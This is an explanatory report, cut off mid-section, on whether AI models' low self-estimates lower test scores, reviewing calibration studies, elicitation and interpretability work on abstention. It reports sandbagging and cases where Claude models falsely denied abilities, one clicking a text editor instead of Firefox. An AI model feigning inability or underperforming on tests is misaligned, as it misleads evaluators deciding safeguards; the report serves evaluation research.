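# Whether AI models' self-assessments of capability depress measured performance

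## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Developers, governments and independent researchers measure what an AI language model can do mostly by giving it a set of tasks and counting how many it completes. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a score that is too low can be as harmful as one that is too high. Low scores have many causes, such as a bad prompt, a missing tool or a short time limit. A less obvious cause is the model's own estimate of what it can do. A model that judges a task to be beyond its ability may decline it, stop early or put in less work, and the test then records a failure on a task the model could have done. Whether this happens often enough to distort test results is an open question. Most models that researchers have measured overestimate their abilities, so anyone who suspects that low self-assessment has lowered a score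 has to show it for that particular model and test.

An exchange with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat assistant, in March 2024 illustrates the question. ChatGPT could run Python programs in a sandbox that contained gcc, a standard compiler for the C programming language, but it tended to respond that it could not compile C code. The programmer Simon Willison wanted it to compile a small extension that adds a sine function to the SQLite database. To prevent that response, he told it to use gcc "like how you showed me the gcc version earlier", referring to a successful call to the compiler earlier in the conversation. ChatGPT then ran the compiler, which exposed a bug in the C code.

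So the model had the ability, and a blunter request might not have revealed it. It is much less clear why the reminder worked. It may have corrected the model's false estimate of its ability, but Willison also named the Python command to use, and that alone may explain the success.

### Terms

*Capability* means what a model can do under the best conditions an evaluator could reasonably arrange. The evaluator may reword the request, supply a compiler or allow more time, but may not give the model the answer. *Measured performance* is the score a model gets on a given test, with given prompts, tools, budget and scoring rule. If an evaluator simply asked ChatGPT to compile a C file and marked a fail when it said it could not, the recorded score would be zero for a task within the model's capability. Nobody can observe capability directly, and the best score so far is only a lower bound on it,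 because someone may later find a better prompt.

*Elicitation* is the attempt to raise that floor by changing prompts, tools, budget or training so that a test shows more of a model's capability. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between a model's score on a first test and its score after thorough elicitation. Much of the work of elicitation goes into the *scaffold*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and more turns. ChatGPT's sandbox was part of its scaffold, and Willison's reminder was elicitation by prompt.

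A *self-assessment* is a model's estimate, stated or internal, of whether it can do a task. A *self-report* is anything a model says about itself when asked, including a stated estimate. Researchers have to infer an internal estimate from the numbers the model computes while producing its output, and it may differ from the stated one. *Belief* here means a stable pattern in a model's responses that works as a belief would, with no claim that the model experiences anything. For example, a model believes in this sense that it can't compile C if it says so under many wordings of the question, turns down requests to compile C, and plans its work around the lack of a compiler. A denial that disappears after one reminder is weak evidence of a belief.

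*Effort* is the reasoning, tool use and time a model spends before it stops. Evaluators can measure it from logs, which is an advantage over research on people.

### How a low estimate could become a low score

Psychologists use the term "metacognition" for the link between judging one's own ability and acting on that judgement. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) describe a loop of two processes: monitoring, in which a system judges its uncertainty, performance or progress, and control, in which it uses those judgements to plan, pick a strategy or reallocate effort. They add that language model researchers have no agreed definition of metacognition and often use the word for any model that revises its own output. The loop is still useful here because a wrong self-estimate doesn't lower a model's score unless it affects the model's behaviour.

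The simplest possibility is that the model declines by answering "I don't know" or "I can't do that". Researchers call this *abstention*, and many tests give no credit for it.

The model may also start and then stop early, or try less throughout. For example, a coding agent with a budget of a hundred tool calls might conclude after ten that a bug has no fix, and submit a note saying so. In a milder case, a model settles for a rough approximation because the exact method looks hopeless. In cases like the coding agent's, the problem is visible in the log, because the agent left most of its budget unused.

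A low self-assessment might also make a model work worse without reducing its effort, though this is the most speculative route. Language models learn from human writing to continue a text in keeping with what came before, and a text whose author starts by claiming to be hopeless at algebra probably contains more bad algebra than most. A model that has just written such a claim might then produce worse algebra itself. Counting its steps would not detect this, because only their quality would have changed.

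The idea that belief in one's ability might affect results comes from research on people. In 1977 the psychologist Albert Bandura introduced the concept of *self-efficacy*, a person's belief that they can do what a task requires. In his theory, this belief influences which tasks people take on, how hard they try and how long they persist when a task gets difficult, so two equally skilled people can get different results. He traced the belief to past success, seeing others succeed, persuasion, and bodily states such as anxiety. Several experiments on language models borrow the concept, but some parts of it apply to models better than others. An experimenter can tell a model that it is able, or show it a record of its successes, but bodily states have no obvious counterpart in a model. Greater confidence also doesn't always help people. Liu and colleagues, summarising research on students,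 note that underconfident students may allocate their effort inefficiently, while poor performers often overestimate themselves and prepare too little. Raising a model's confidence might therefore reduce its effort.

### Two rival explanations

A model may answer "I can't" for reasons unrelated to any estimate of its ability. It may be unwilling to do the task and phrase its refusal as an inability, or it may underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging* when it happens on a test.

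*Won't vs. Can't*, a post on the research blog of the AI company Anthropic, collects cases in which a model says it can't do something but unwillingness looks like the better explanation. One prompt asked Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, whether it was able, "morality aside", to draw a given subject as ASCII art (pictures made of text characters). The model said yes for a cat, a mango and two friends, and it drew the cat. For a bomb, death and a person bullying another person, it denied being able to draw with text characters at all. The researchers tried several pairs of pleasant and unpleasant subjects, and about three quarters split this way, while none split the opposite way. Difficulty does not explain why the model said yes to a cute puppy but denied that it could draw a "demonic half-starved zombie puppy" in any format, even though an estimate of skill might vary somewhat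 with the subject.

A second set of examples is less clear. Researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku to search GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for projects on different subjects. It listed projects for "delicious fish" but said it could not search GitHub for "rotten fish". The denial was literally true because the model had no internet access, and its lists for the pleasanter subjects came at best from memory.

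In one case, an early version of a later release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet could operate a computer, and copies of it had spent hours browsing Wikipedia for a tester. When the tester asked a new copy to find photographs of the tester on the web, it said it had no internet access. The tester then asked what would happen if it clicked on the Firefox browser. It offered to demonstrate, but clicked on the text editor next to Firefox instead.

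Anthropic makes no strong claim about how common this behaviour is or why it occurs, and its researchers picked the examples by hand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not show the pattern for ASCII art. The drawing prompt asked what the model was "physically" able to do, and Anthropic raises the possibility that this word left the model unsure of its abilities, so that the unpleasantness of the subject decided its answer. If so, the denial came from both an uncertain self-assessment and an unwillingness to draw bombs, and the two causes are hard to separate. The post calls all of these cases sandbagging. For the question here, it is more helpful to reserve "sandbagging" for deliberate underperformance on a test, and to say that a model has refused when it turns down a picture of a bomb and gives a false reason.

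### What declining costs

Simple arithmetic gives the cost of declining. On a test that awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank,

score = share attempted × accuracy when attempted.

Suppose a model attempts 80 of 100 questions, declines the other 20, and gets 60 right. Its accuracy on attempted questions is 60/80, or 0.75, and its score is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. The evaluator then reruns the same questions and requires an answer to every one. This time the model gets 70 right and scores 1.00 × 0.70 = 0.70, so declining had lowered its score by ten percentage points.

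If the model's answers to the original 80 questions stay the same, the ten extra right answers all came from the 20 it had declined, so its accuracy on those was 0.50. The loss is always the share of questions declined times the accuracy on them, here 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10. The model chose fairly well, since it declined questions on which it was weaker, but it still lost points. An evaluator who assumed it was equally accurate on the declined questions would have predicted a score of 75 and overstated the loss by half. Lucky guesses can also inflate the measured loss. If each question had four options, a model that knew nothing would gain five points on average by guessing on 20 of them.

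The same trade-off appears in real results. IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*, an article about OpenAI's research, describes a comparison on SimpleQA, a test on which a model can either answer or say that it does not know. OpenAI's o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than a small GPT-5 model, but it guessed much more often and gave a wrong answer 75% of the time. The GPT-5 model said more often that it did not know and made fewer errors. Because these are two different models, the gap between their scores reflects both willingness to guess and knowledge. Separating the two requires rerunning one model on the same questions.

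The formula cannot isolate the other routes, lost effort and worse work, because both are counted only in the accuracy term. A model that attempts all 100 questions but gives up halfway through ten it could have solved may also end with 60 right. Its score is then 1.00 × 0.60 = 0.60, the same as the score of the model that left 20 questions blank.

### What would count as an effect of belief

Ten points lost to declining are not yet ten points lost to low self-assessment. The evaluator who made the model answer everything changed the rules of the test and may have left the model's view of its own ability exactly where it was. The effect at issue is the difference in score when only the belief changes:

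effect = score with the higher belief − score with the lower belief,

where the model's ability, the task, the tools and the budget are the same on both sides. A positive number means that the lower belief costs points. To return to the example, suppose the evaluator leaves the model free to decline, succeeds in raising its belief in its own ability, and sees it attempt 90 questions and get 65 right. That change in belief is worth five points. The remaining five might come from instructions that discourage guessing, from trained habit, or from doubt that the evaluator failed to shift.

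Even a strong correlation between low confidence and failure does not establish that low self-assessments depress performance. If one model predicts it will solve 30% of a test and solves 30%, and another predicts 80% and solves 80%, confidence and score rise together. Yet both models may have scored as high as they could, with their predictions simply reflecting their different abilities. The same correlation appears across tasks within a single model, because hard problems produce both low confidence and errors, and the low confidence need not cause the errors.

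Researchers hope to find a link between low confidence and failure. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. *Discrimination*, which Liu and colleagues call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well confidence separates the tasks a model will pass from those it will fail. A model that does well on both will show a tight link between low confidence and failure even if its confidence doesn't affect its work. Timing can also produce the link, since a model that states its confidence after a failed attempt may just be describing that attempt.

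An experiment that changed only a model's belief about its own capability would settle the question. This is hard to do because experimenters can change a model's beliefs only through prompts, training or direct changes to its internal computations, and each of these tends to change other things as well. For example, the prompt "You can do this, so keep going" raises the model's estimate of its ability but also tells it to keep trying.

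Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, came fairly close. They injected concepts into the internal processing of Qwen-32B, an openly available model, as it read an earlier part of its context, then tested whether it could detect the injection. By default the model reported only 0.3% of injections and otherwise denied that anything had happened. When the researchers added a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. In a test with nine concepts, the information its answers carried about which one had been injected also rose, from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, so the model was not just saying yes more often. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would carry about 3.17 bits. Even without the document, the researchers found clear signs of detection inside the model using the logit lens, a technique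 that translates a model's intermediate computations into word predictions. These signs weakened in the final layers, just before the output.

This is a large elicitation gap, and changing what the model read about its own abilities closed part of it. But as well as raising the model's estimate of its abilities, the document may have made it more willing to report strange internal states that it would otherwise deny out of trained habit. In that case, part of the gap was again due to unwillingness. The task is also unusual because the model had to report on its own processing, and a belief that introspection is impossible is almost an answer to that task in itself. The effect might be much weaker on other tasks. For example, a document arguing that AI systems can do algebra might improve a model's algebra very little.

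## How accurately language models judge what they can do

A low self-assessment can lower a model's score only if the model has an estimate of its own ability and that estimate is wrong. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, examined whether models have such estimates. The researchers asked models to propose answers and then estimate how likely each was to be true. They also trained models to predict whether they would know the answer to a question before proposing one. Large models did fairly well at both tasks, but the trained predictions were less reliable on kinds of question that the training had not covered.

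Most research since then has examined models' confidence in finished answers. Estimates made before an attempt matter more for this report, because a low estimate can keep a model from attempting the task.

### How researchers measure an estimate

Researchers show the model a task, ask it to estimate its chance of success as a percentage, and then have it attempt the task in a separate session. They can also ask for an estimate after the model has answered or, on a long task, after every step. An estimate made after the answer can't cause the model to decline the task, but it may lead the model to revise its answer.

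Suppose a model rates its chances on five tasks at 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%. It passes the tasks it rated 90%, 80% and 60%, and fails the other two. Its average estimate is 70% and its success rate is 60%, so it is overconfident by ten percentage points.

The average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy can hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose a model is 90% confident in ten answers and 60% confident in ten others, and gets seven right in each group. Its confidence is 20 points too high in the first group and 10 points too low in the second, but on average it looks only five points overconfident. *Expected calibration error*, a common measure, avoids this cancelling by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the sizes of the gaps, which gives 15 points here. However, it doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

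Researchers mostly measure discrimination with the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen pass received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. In the five-task example, three passes and two failures make six pairs. The pass has the higher estimate in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. If the model added ten points to every estimate, its overconfidence would double but its AUROC would stay at 0.83.

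Among the five tasks, the model estimated a 60% chance of success on one it could do and 70% on one it could not. If it declined every task below 65%, it would lose a point on the first, even though it overestimates itself on average. General overconfidence therefore makes large losses from low self-assessment less likely, but it doesn't rule out losses on particular tasks.

### Forecasts on coding tasks

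In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested how well models estimate their chance of success before and during an attempt. They first tested Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python problems that a model solves in a single response. They told the model not to solve the problem yet, warned that a later failure would have very serious consequences, and asked for its chance of success as a percentage. The model wrote the code in a separate run.

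Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, despite the warning. Most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would succeed at from tasks they would fail. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and seemed better at making this distinction, although most Claude models were still worse at it than several of the Llama and GPT models. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trends.

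Reasoning models work through a problem in hidden text before they respond, so they could have solved the whole task before giving a percentage. The researchers prevented this by setting the models' reasoning budget to zero, which means the results are for a weakened form of those models.

A second set of tasks, from SWE-bench Verified, avoided the problem because they take too much work to finish in hidden reasoning. In each one, a model has to fix a reported bug in a real software project, which takes many tool calls. Barkan and colleagues ran five OpenAI and five Claude models on 499 of these tasks, allowed 70 tool calls per task, and asked for a new estimate after every call.

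Most models' estimates did not improve as they got to know the task, contrary to the researchers' expectations. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, so at first their estimates got better at distinguishing those tasks from the ones they would fail. Their confidence on the tasks they would fail then gradually rose too, and in the later steps their estimates distinguished the two groups less well than at the start. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

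If an agent gives up on a solvable task because it comes to doubt that it can succeed, its confidence should fall as it works. On average, most of these models' confidence did not fall, which is some evidence against early pessimism as a common cause of failure on this kind of work. The evidence is limited because the models were told in the prompt that the experiment measured the accuracy of their forecasts more than their success, and because an average over 499 tasks can hide a few that a model gave up on. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025, and later models may behave differently.

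### What overconfidence costs

Too much confidence can also lower results when a model has to choose which tasks to take on. Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine contracts, each for one BigCodeBench problem. A correct solution earned a dollar, an incorrect one cost a dollar, and declining cost nothing. Each problem was equally likely to come from a set of 271 that all the original models had solved or a set of 193 that all of them had failed. Every model went through all 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of these two types. Within a series, the model could see earlier contracts and their results, so it could learn from them.

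In this set-up,

expected profit per contract = 0.5 × share of solvable contracts accepted − 0.5 × share of unsolvable contracts accepted.

A model that accepts every contract, or accepts contracts at random, breaks even on average. A model that judges its own ability perfectly earns 50 cents per contract, and one that accepts 80% of the solvable contracts and 40% of the unsolvable ones earns 20 cents per contract.

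GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to decline contracts. By the fifth, it was accepting about half, and its profits rose. Other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned far more by the end. Their ability to tell solvable contracts from unsolvable ones improved only slightly. They had some of this ability from the start, but gained little from it until they began to decline contracts.

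The models' choices fitted their stated estimates closely. At any given balance, a model accepted nearly all contracts above a certain percentage and declined nearly all below it. From these thresholds the researchers worked out how strongly each model disliked losing money. At the threshold, accepting and declining are equally attractive, so

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

where p is the threshold, w is the model's current balance and u is the value it places on a balance. The scale is arbitrary, so one can set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. If a model with a balance of zero accepts only above 80%, then 0.8 + 0.2 × u(−1) = 0, which gives u(−1) = −4. In other words, a dollar lost weighs four times as much as a dollar gained. By this calculation all the models were averse to risk, which would explain why a small drop in confidence led to a large drop in acceptances. Even at the ninth contract,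 every model's average estimate was still above the true 50%.

But a threshold of 80% could also arise if the model partly corrects for percentages that run high, and so treats a stated 80% as an even bet. The calculation takes the stated percentages as the model's real estimates, so it can't be used to distinguish this correction from loss aversion. The set-up may also have affected the results, because it encouraged consistency and caution. Each model wrote its percentage immediately before its decision, and the instructions were to decline when unsure and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

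The caution that raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's profits would have lowered its score on an ordinary test, which counts only successes. The model accepted about half of the contracts, and half were solvable, so for every unsolvable contract it accepted, it must have declined roughly one that it could have completed. Each of those declined contracts would count as a failure. A model can therefore lose points by declining tasks it could do, even while its stated estimates are too high.

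### Measuring confidence without asking for it

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), Christopher Ackerman tests models without relying on their stated confidence, an approach borrowed from research on animals, which can't report theirs. In his Delegate Game, a model either answers a question itself or passes it to a teammate, and scores if whoever answers is right. A model that knows its own weak points should give the teammate the questions it got wrong in an earlier run. In the Second Chance Game, the model learns that its previous answer to a question was wrong but does not see that answer. To do better, it has to work out what it would have said and choose something else.

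According to Liu and colleagues, models could sometimes anticipate their own answers and use their confidence on factual and reasoning questions, though the survey treats this as a sign that the skill may depend on the task. The Delegate Game is closer to evaluators' concern than a stated percentage is, because passing on a question is a way of declining it. However, a model could still do fairly well without any knowledge of itself by passing on questions that would look hard to anyone.

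Researchers can also train a *probe*, a small classifier, on a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Iván Vicente Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly before the model began to answer. The probes predicted success better than the models' stated confidence did, but they generalized poorly to questions that require mathematical reasoning.

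A probe that accurately predicts whether a model will succeed shows only that the model's activations contain information about likely success. Researchers train the probe on many examples of the model's passes and failures, so it may pick up patterns that play no part in the model's own decisions. Liu and colleagues report that models often fail to adapt their behaviour even when their activations contain this information, though some internal signals do cause a model to decline. For an evaluator, cases in which a probe predicts success but the model says it will fail would be good candidates for underestimates.

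### How the question changes the estimate

Part of the overconfidence researchers measure comes from asking a model how well it did after it has answered. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, showed this with a method called *Answer-Free Confidence Estimation*. They gave a model ten multiple-choice science questions and asked only how many it could get right, then had it answer them in a separate prompt. For comparison, they had models answer ten questions and then estimate how many they had got right. Both versions ask for a number out of ten, so the main difference is whether the model answers first. The calibration errors below are in percentage points.

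| Model | Expert physics, answers first | Expert physics, estimate only | College biology, answers first | College biology, estimate only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 45.6 | 16.7 | 5.0 | 17.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 65.0 | 16.7 | 7.9 | 17.1 |
| GPT-4o | 32.2 | 21.1 | 5.0 | 3.6 |

Asking for the estimate alone removed much of the error on expert physics, where the models got between a quarter and two fifths of the questions right. It made two models' estimates worse on college biology, where the models got about nine in ten right. These two must have become underconfident on at least some sets of questions, since a model that gets 90% right can overestimate its score by at most ten points on average, and an error of 17 points is larger than that. Xu and colleagues compare this to people, who tend to underrate themselves on easy tasks and overrate themselves on hard ones, although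 the models' estimates changed less with difficulty.

The researchers suspect that producing answers leaves the model less able to judge them, so it falls back on a typical confidence level. They did not test this explanation directly. They also found that stated confidence can change while ability stays the same. Models reported lower confidence when told to answer as a layman than when told to answer as an expert, but their accuracy was similar.

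How accurately models judge themselves also depends on which quality they are asked to rate. In *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), twelve models completed 38 kinds of task and then rated each attempt from 1 to 10 for confidence, effort, ability, understanding and three emotional qualities such as pleasantness. Ratings of effort and ability usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did. The AUROC of each model's most accurate type of rating was on average 6.7 to 10.1 percentage points higher than that of its confidence rating, depending on the group of models and the difficulty of the tasks. These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the most accurate type after seeing the results.

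Effort ratings worked best on reasoning tasks, while confidence and ability ratings did better on factual recall. Larger models gave lower effort ratings than smaller ones on the same tasks, which suggests that the rating depends on the model as well as the task.

Those ratings came after the answer, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues also had six models reflect before a set of hard tasks, with the option to decline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28.2% right when it had to answer everything. On the questions it chose to answer, it got 32.2% right without reflection, 35.2% after reflecting on its confidence and 39.4% after reflecting on the effort required. These percentages leave out the declined questions, so they do not show how many correct answers it gave up. Reflection made Gemini 3 Flash's ratings more informative, but its accuracy on answered questions rose only from 52.4% to 52.8–53.2%, because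 it did not use the ratings well when deciding what to decline.

Rewording a question matters much less than changing its substance. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked six models to predict their own behaviour on five kinds of task, then rewrote the questions in three ways, such as paraphrasing them or dropping the required answer format. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, never moved by more than 0.02. Evaluators should therefore worry less about phrasing than about what they ask for and whether the model has already answered.

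### General self-ratings

Evaluators sometimes want to know how a model rates itself overall rather than on a particular problem. Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, gave ten models the General Self-Efficacy Scale, which psychologists use to measure people's belief in their ability to cope. Respondents rate ten statements from 1 ("not at all true") to 4 ("exactly true"); one is that they can always get through a hard problem with enough effort. Totals run from 10 to 40. Adults average 29.55.

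The models averaged 22.9 when they took the questionnaire without doing a task first. When the researchers repeated it under the same conditions, 95% of individual ratings were identical across three runs. Some models' scores changed a great deal between conditions. Qwen3-30B scored the minimum of 10 with no task and 30 after three maths questions. But Grok 4 scored 31 in every condition, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 18.

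These totals are weak evidence of how the models rate their skills. The models gave their highest ratings to a statement about finding several solutions to a problem, and their lowest to one about getting what one wants despite opposition. A model may reject the second statement because it does not claim to have aims of its own, which would lower its total without reflecting any doubt about maths.

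The self-assessment scores also did not track performance reliably. All ten models answered all three maths questions and all three common-sense questions correctly, so these results can't show whether higher scores go with better work. They do show that a model can score well below the human average on the scale and still do the task. The models differed only in summarising three texts, where Grok 4, which had the highest score on the scale, was one of two models that missed details in a non-medical text. Three texts are too few to establish a pattern in either direction.

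*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of broad self-ratings. Four models predicted missing facts about people or events from tables of data, on 316 tasks from 31 datasets. The researchers also described tasks to the models and asked how well they expected to do, for example on a scale from 1 to 5. These ratings predicted success less well than the spread of a model's actual predictions, which can be measured without the correct answers.

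One reason may be that skill varied widely within a subject. For GPT-4o-mini, differences between datasets accounted for only 19% of the variation in performance, and the rest came from differences between tasks on the same data. A model that rates itself "good with medical data" would therefore be wrong about many individual tasks, even if the rating were fair on average.

### Where underestimates appear

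Clear underestimates are rare in this research, and most involve tasks the model does well. The biology results fit that pattern. In a footnote, Liu and colleagues say that small models are overconfident on most kinds of task and large models mainly on hard ones, so easier tasks are a likely place to find large models underconfident. They also cite a coaching task on which models tended to underrate themselves, but warn that experiments of this type often use fewer than 50 examples.

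Effort ratings also produced some underestimates. Bhattacharyya and colleagues converted the ratings into estimated chances of success, treating high effort as a low chance, and for some models the estimates fell below actual accuracy. But a model that rates a task 8 out of 10 for effort might also rate its chance of success as high, so a high effort rating is not itself a prediction of failure.

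Denials of a specific ability may be a more important source of depressed performance. In the earlier cases of ChatGPT with its compiler and Qwen-32B with injected concepts, the issue was whether the model could do something at all, which percentages on standard test questions would not have revealed. For example, people who write a benchmark of Python problems assume that the model knows it can write Python.

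### What a self-report is evidence of

Even an accurate self-report may contain only what an outsider could have guessed. Zeng and colleagues asked 18 models questions about their own behaviour, such as whether a change to a prompt would change their answer, and ran the models to check. They measured skill as a model's score minus the score of a simple rule that ignores the details of each case. For instance, if changes to the prompt alter a model's answer only 5% of the time, a rule that always predicts "no change" scores 0.95, so a model that scores 0.96 has a skill of 0.01. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of 0.147, where 1 is the maximum. In one example, GPT-5.5 predicted that a short misleading statement would not change its answer to a maths problem, but the statement changed the answer in nine out of ten trials.

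In one of the tasks, a model estimates how likely it is to answer a question correctly. By default the prompt includes the correct answer, so the model judges whether it would reach a known result, which is easier than predicting success on an unsolved problem. Even so, Claude Opus 4.7 gave itself a 60% chance on a question that it answered incorrectly in all five trials.

Training improved these predictions, but the researchers found no consistent sign that it gave models private knowledge of themselves. In some comparisons, a trained Qwen model predicted a Llama model's behaviour better than the trained Llama model did. Another pair of models showed an advantage for self-prediction on one task. Evaluators can run the same check by asking a second model to forecast the first one's results. If the second model forecasts equally well, the first model's self-report adds nothing to what can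 be inferred from the task description.

A model's statement that it can't do a task is a reason to test the task again under better conditions, but it is weak evidence about capability until someone does. A claim that it can do the task is even weaker evidence, because models often overrate themselves. Percentage estimates of success are more useful for comparing tasks. If a model's estimates distinguish its successes from its failures better than chance, an evaluator can expect more failures among the tasks it rates lowest.

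An evaluator can also use the percentages to estimate how much low self-assessment could reduce a model's score. Suppose a model rates its chance of success below 50% on 40 of 200 tasks, and the evaluator requires it to attempt them all in a separate session. If it passes 10 of the 40, declining those 40 would have lowered its score by five percentage points. That figure leaves out any loss from reduced effort.

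## How a model decides between answering and saying it does not know

On ordinary tests, a model either answers or says that it doesn't know. The tests don't ask for a percentage confidence, so any estimate behind that choice stays in the model's internal processing. Researchers have worked out part of how models make this choice on factual questions by finding signals inside a model, strengthening or weakening them, and counting how often the model then declines to answer.

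### Recognising a name

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that some models carry a signal for whether they recognise a name. The study looked mainly at Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, and used a *sparse autoencoder*, which rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few components, called *latents*, from a very large set. Many latents respond to one recognisable thing, such as a topic.

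The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, counted it as unknown if the model got everything wrong, and dropped the rest. They then scored every latent:

separation score = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it.

A latent that responds to 90% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85, the difference between the two rates. To find latents that respond mainly to unknown entities, the researchers reversed the subtraction. They ranked each latent by its lowest score across entity types, so a latent that picked out only famous films would rank low.

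In the smallest Gemma 2 model, one latent responded to familiar names such as "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another to unfamiliar ones such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The most general latents were in the middle layers, so the signal exists well before the model produces an answer. In a test with 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the latents for unfamiliar names responded more often and those for familiar names less often.

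The chat version of Gemma 2 declines some questions about unknown entities by saying that it lacks the information. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unfamiliarity signal to its activations, it declined almost all of 100 such questions. When they altered the model's weights so that it could no longer produce the signal, it declined far fewer. Adding the unfamiliarity signal also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player it knew. Adding the familiarity signal made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist.

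So a false signal of unfamiliarity can make a model decline a question it could have answered. But the added signals were about twice as large as the model's entire activation at that point, much stronger than any signal it would normally receive. The effects were also weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

The unfamiliarity signal may also interfere with recall. When a model answers a question about a player, parts of it called attention heads carry facts from the player's name to the place where the model produces the answer. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones, and adding the unfamiliarity signal to a known name reduced their attention to it. If that makes recall worse, a false signal could lower accuracy even in a model that isn't allowed to decline, and a low self-assessment would be making the model's work worse without reducing its effort.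 The evidence is a drop in attention, though, not a measured drop in accuracy.

When asked whether it was sure it knew a given entity, Gemma 2 leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities, and adding the signals shifted its answers only slightly. A model's reports about its own knowledge can therefore differ from the signal that leads it to decline to answer.

### A default towards "can't answer"

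Researchers at Anthropic later traced a fuller version of the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke the model's activations into *features*, which are similar to latents, and mapped which features raised or lowered others on a given prompt. In one case, they asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it replied that it could find no record of a sports figure with that name.

A group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default whenever the model is in a conversation with a user. When the user asks which sport a person plays and the name is unfamiliar, the name activates a second group of features, which strengthens the first. Features for sports also push the model to name a sport, but the push to decline is stronger. If the question is about Michael Jordan instead, features for known entities and known answers become active and suppress the "can't answer" features,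 and the model answers "Basketball".

The default of declining appears to come from training the model as an assistant. When the researchers gave Haiku the start of a sentence about Batkin's sport outside a conversation, it completed the sentence with "Pickleball". Developers train models to decline in this way, and Ferrando and colleagues note that Google included examples in Gemma 2's training to reduce made-up answers. The latents that control declining in the chat model came from a version of Gemma 2 without chat training, so chat training seems to have attached declining to a recognition signal that already existed.

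Interventions on Haiku mostly confirmed the account. Strengthening the known-answer features made the model name a seemingly random sport for Batkin, such as chess. Weakening them on the Jordan question sometimes produced replies like "Underspecified". However, activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. Most effects also required pushing the features far beyond their normal range. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

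A mechanism like this can go wrong in two ways. In the first, the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact it was asked for. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a well-known paper that he didn't write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them, Haiku declined to answer.

The second error would lower a test score, because the model declines a question it could have answered when the name isn't familiar enough to override its default of declining. This wouldn't require a judgment that the question is beyond its ability, because the model declines unless something indicates that it can answer. The published examples from Haiku don't include a clear case. Haiku declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, but it made one up when forced to answer, so declining hadn't lost it a correct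 answer.

These signals are a narrow form of self-assessment. Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don’t Know* (2025) that a model's internal states reflect how it recalls knowledge, not whether its answer is true. The Karpathy example fits their view, since a familiar name was enough to produce a false answer. Ferrando and colleagues warn that the signals may be specific to recalling facts, so they may explain little about how a model decides that it can't fix a bug or prove a theorem.

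A model may also have internal information about its likely errors and still answer. Ferrando and colleagues examined questions that an early Gemma chat model answered rather than declined. They found a latent, active before the answer, that separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. The LessWrong forum post *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* similarly reports that Llama 3.1 8B had a clear internal signal for whether a question has an answer, but that this signal was separate from the model's tendency to abstain.

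### Whether confidence causes a model to decline

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, of confidence in general. The researchers gave models 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, converted to multiple choice with four options. In the first round, the models had to answer. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to its chosen option, then rescaled these probabilities to match the model's accuracy more closely. In the second round, the models could abstain by choosing a fifth option.

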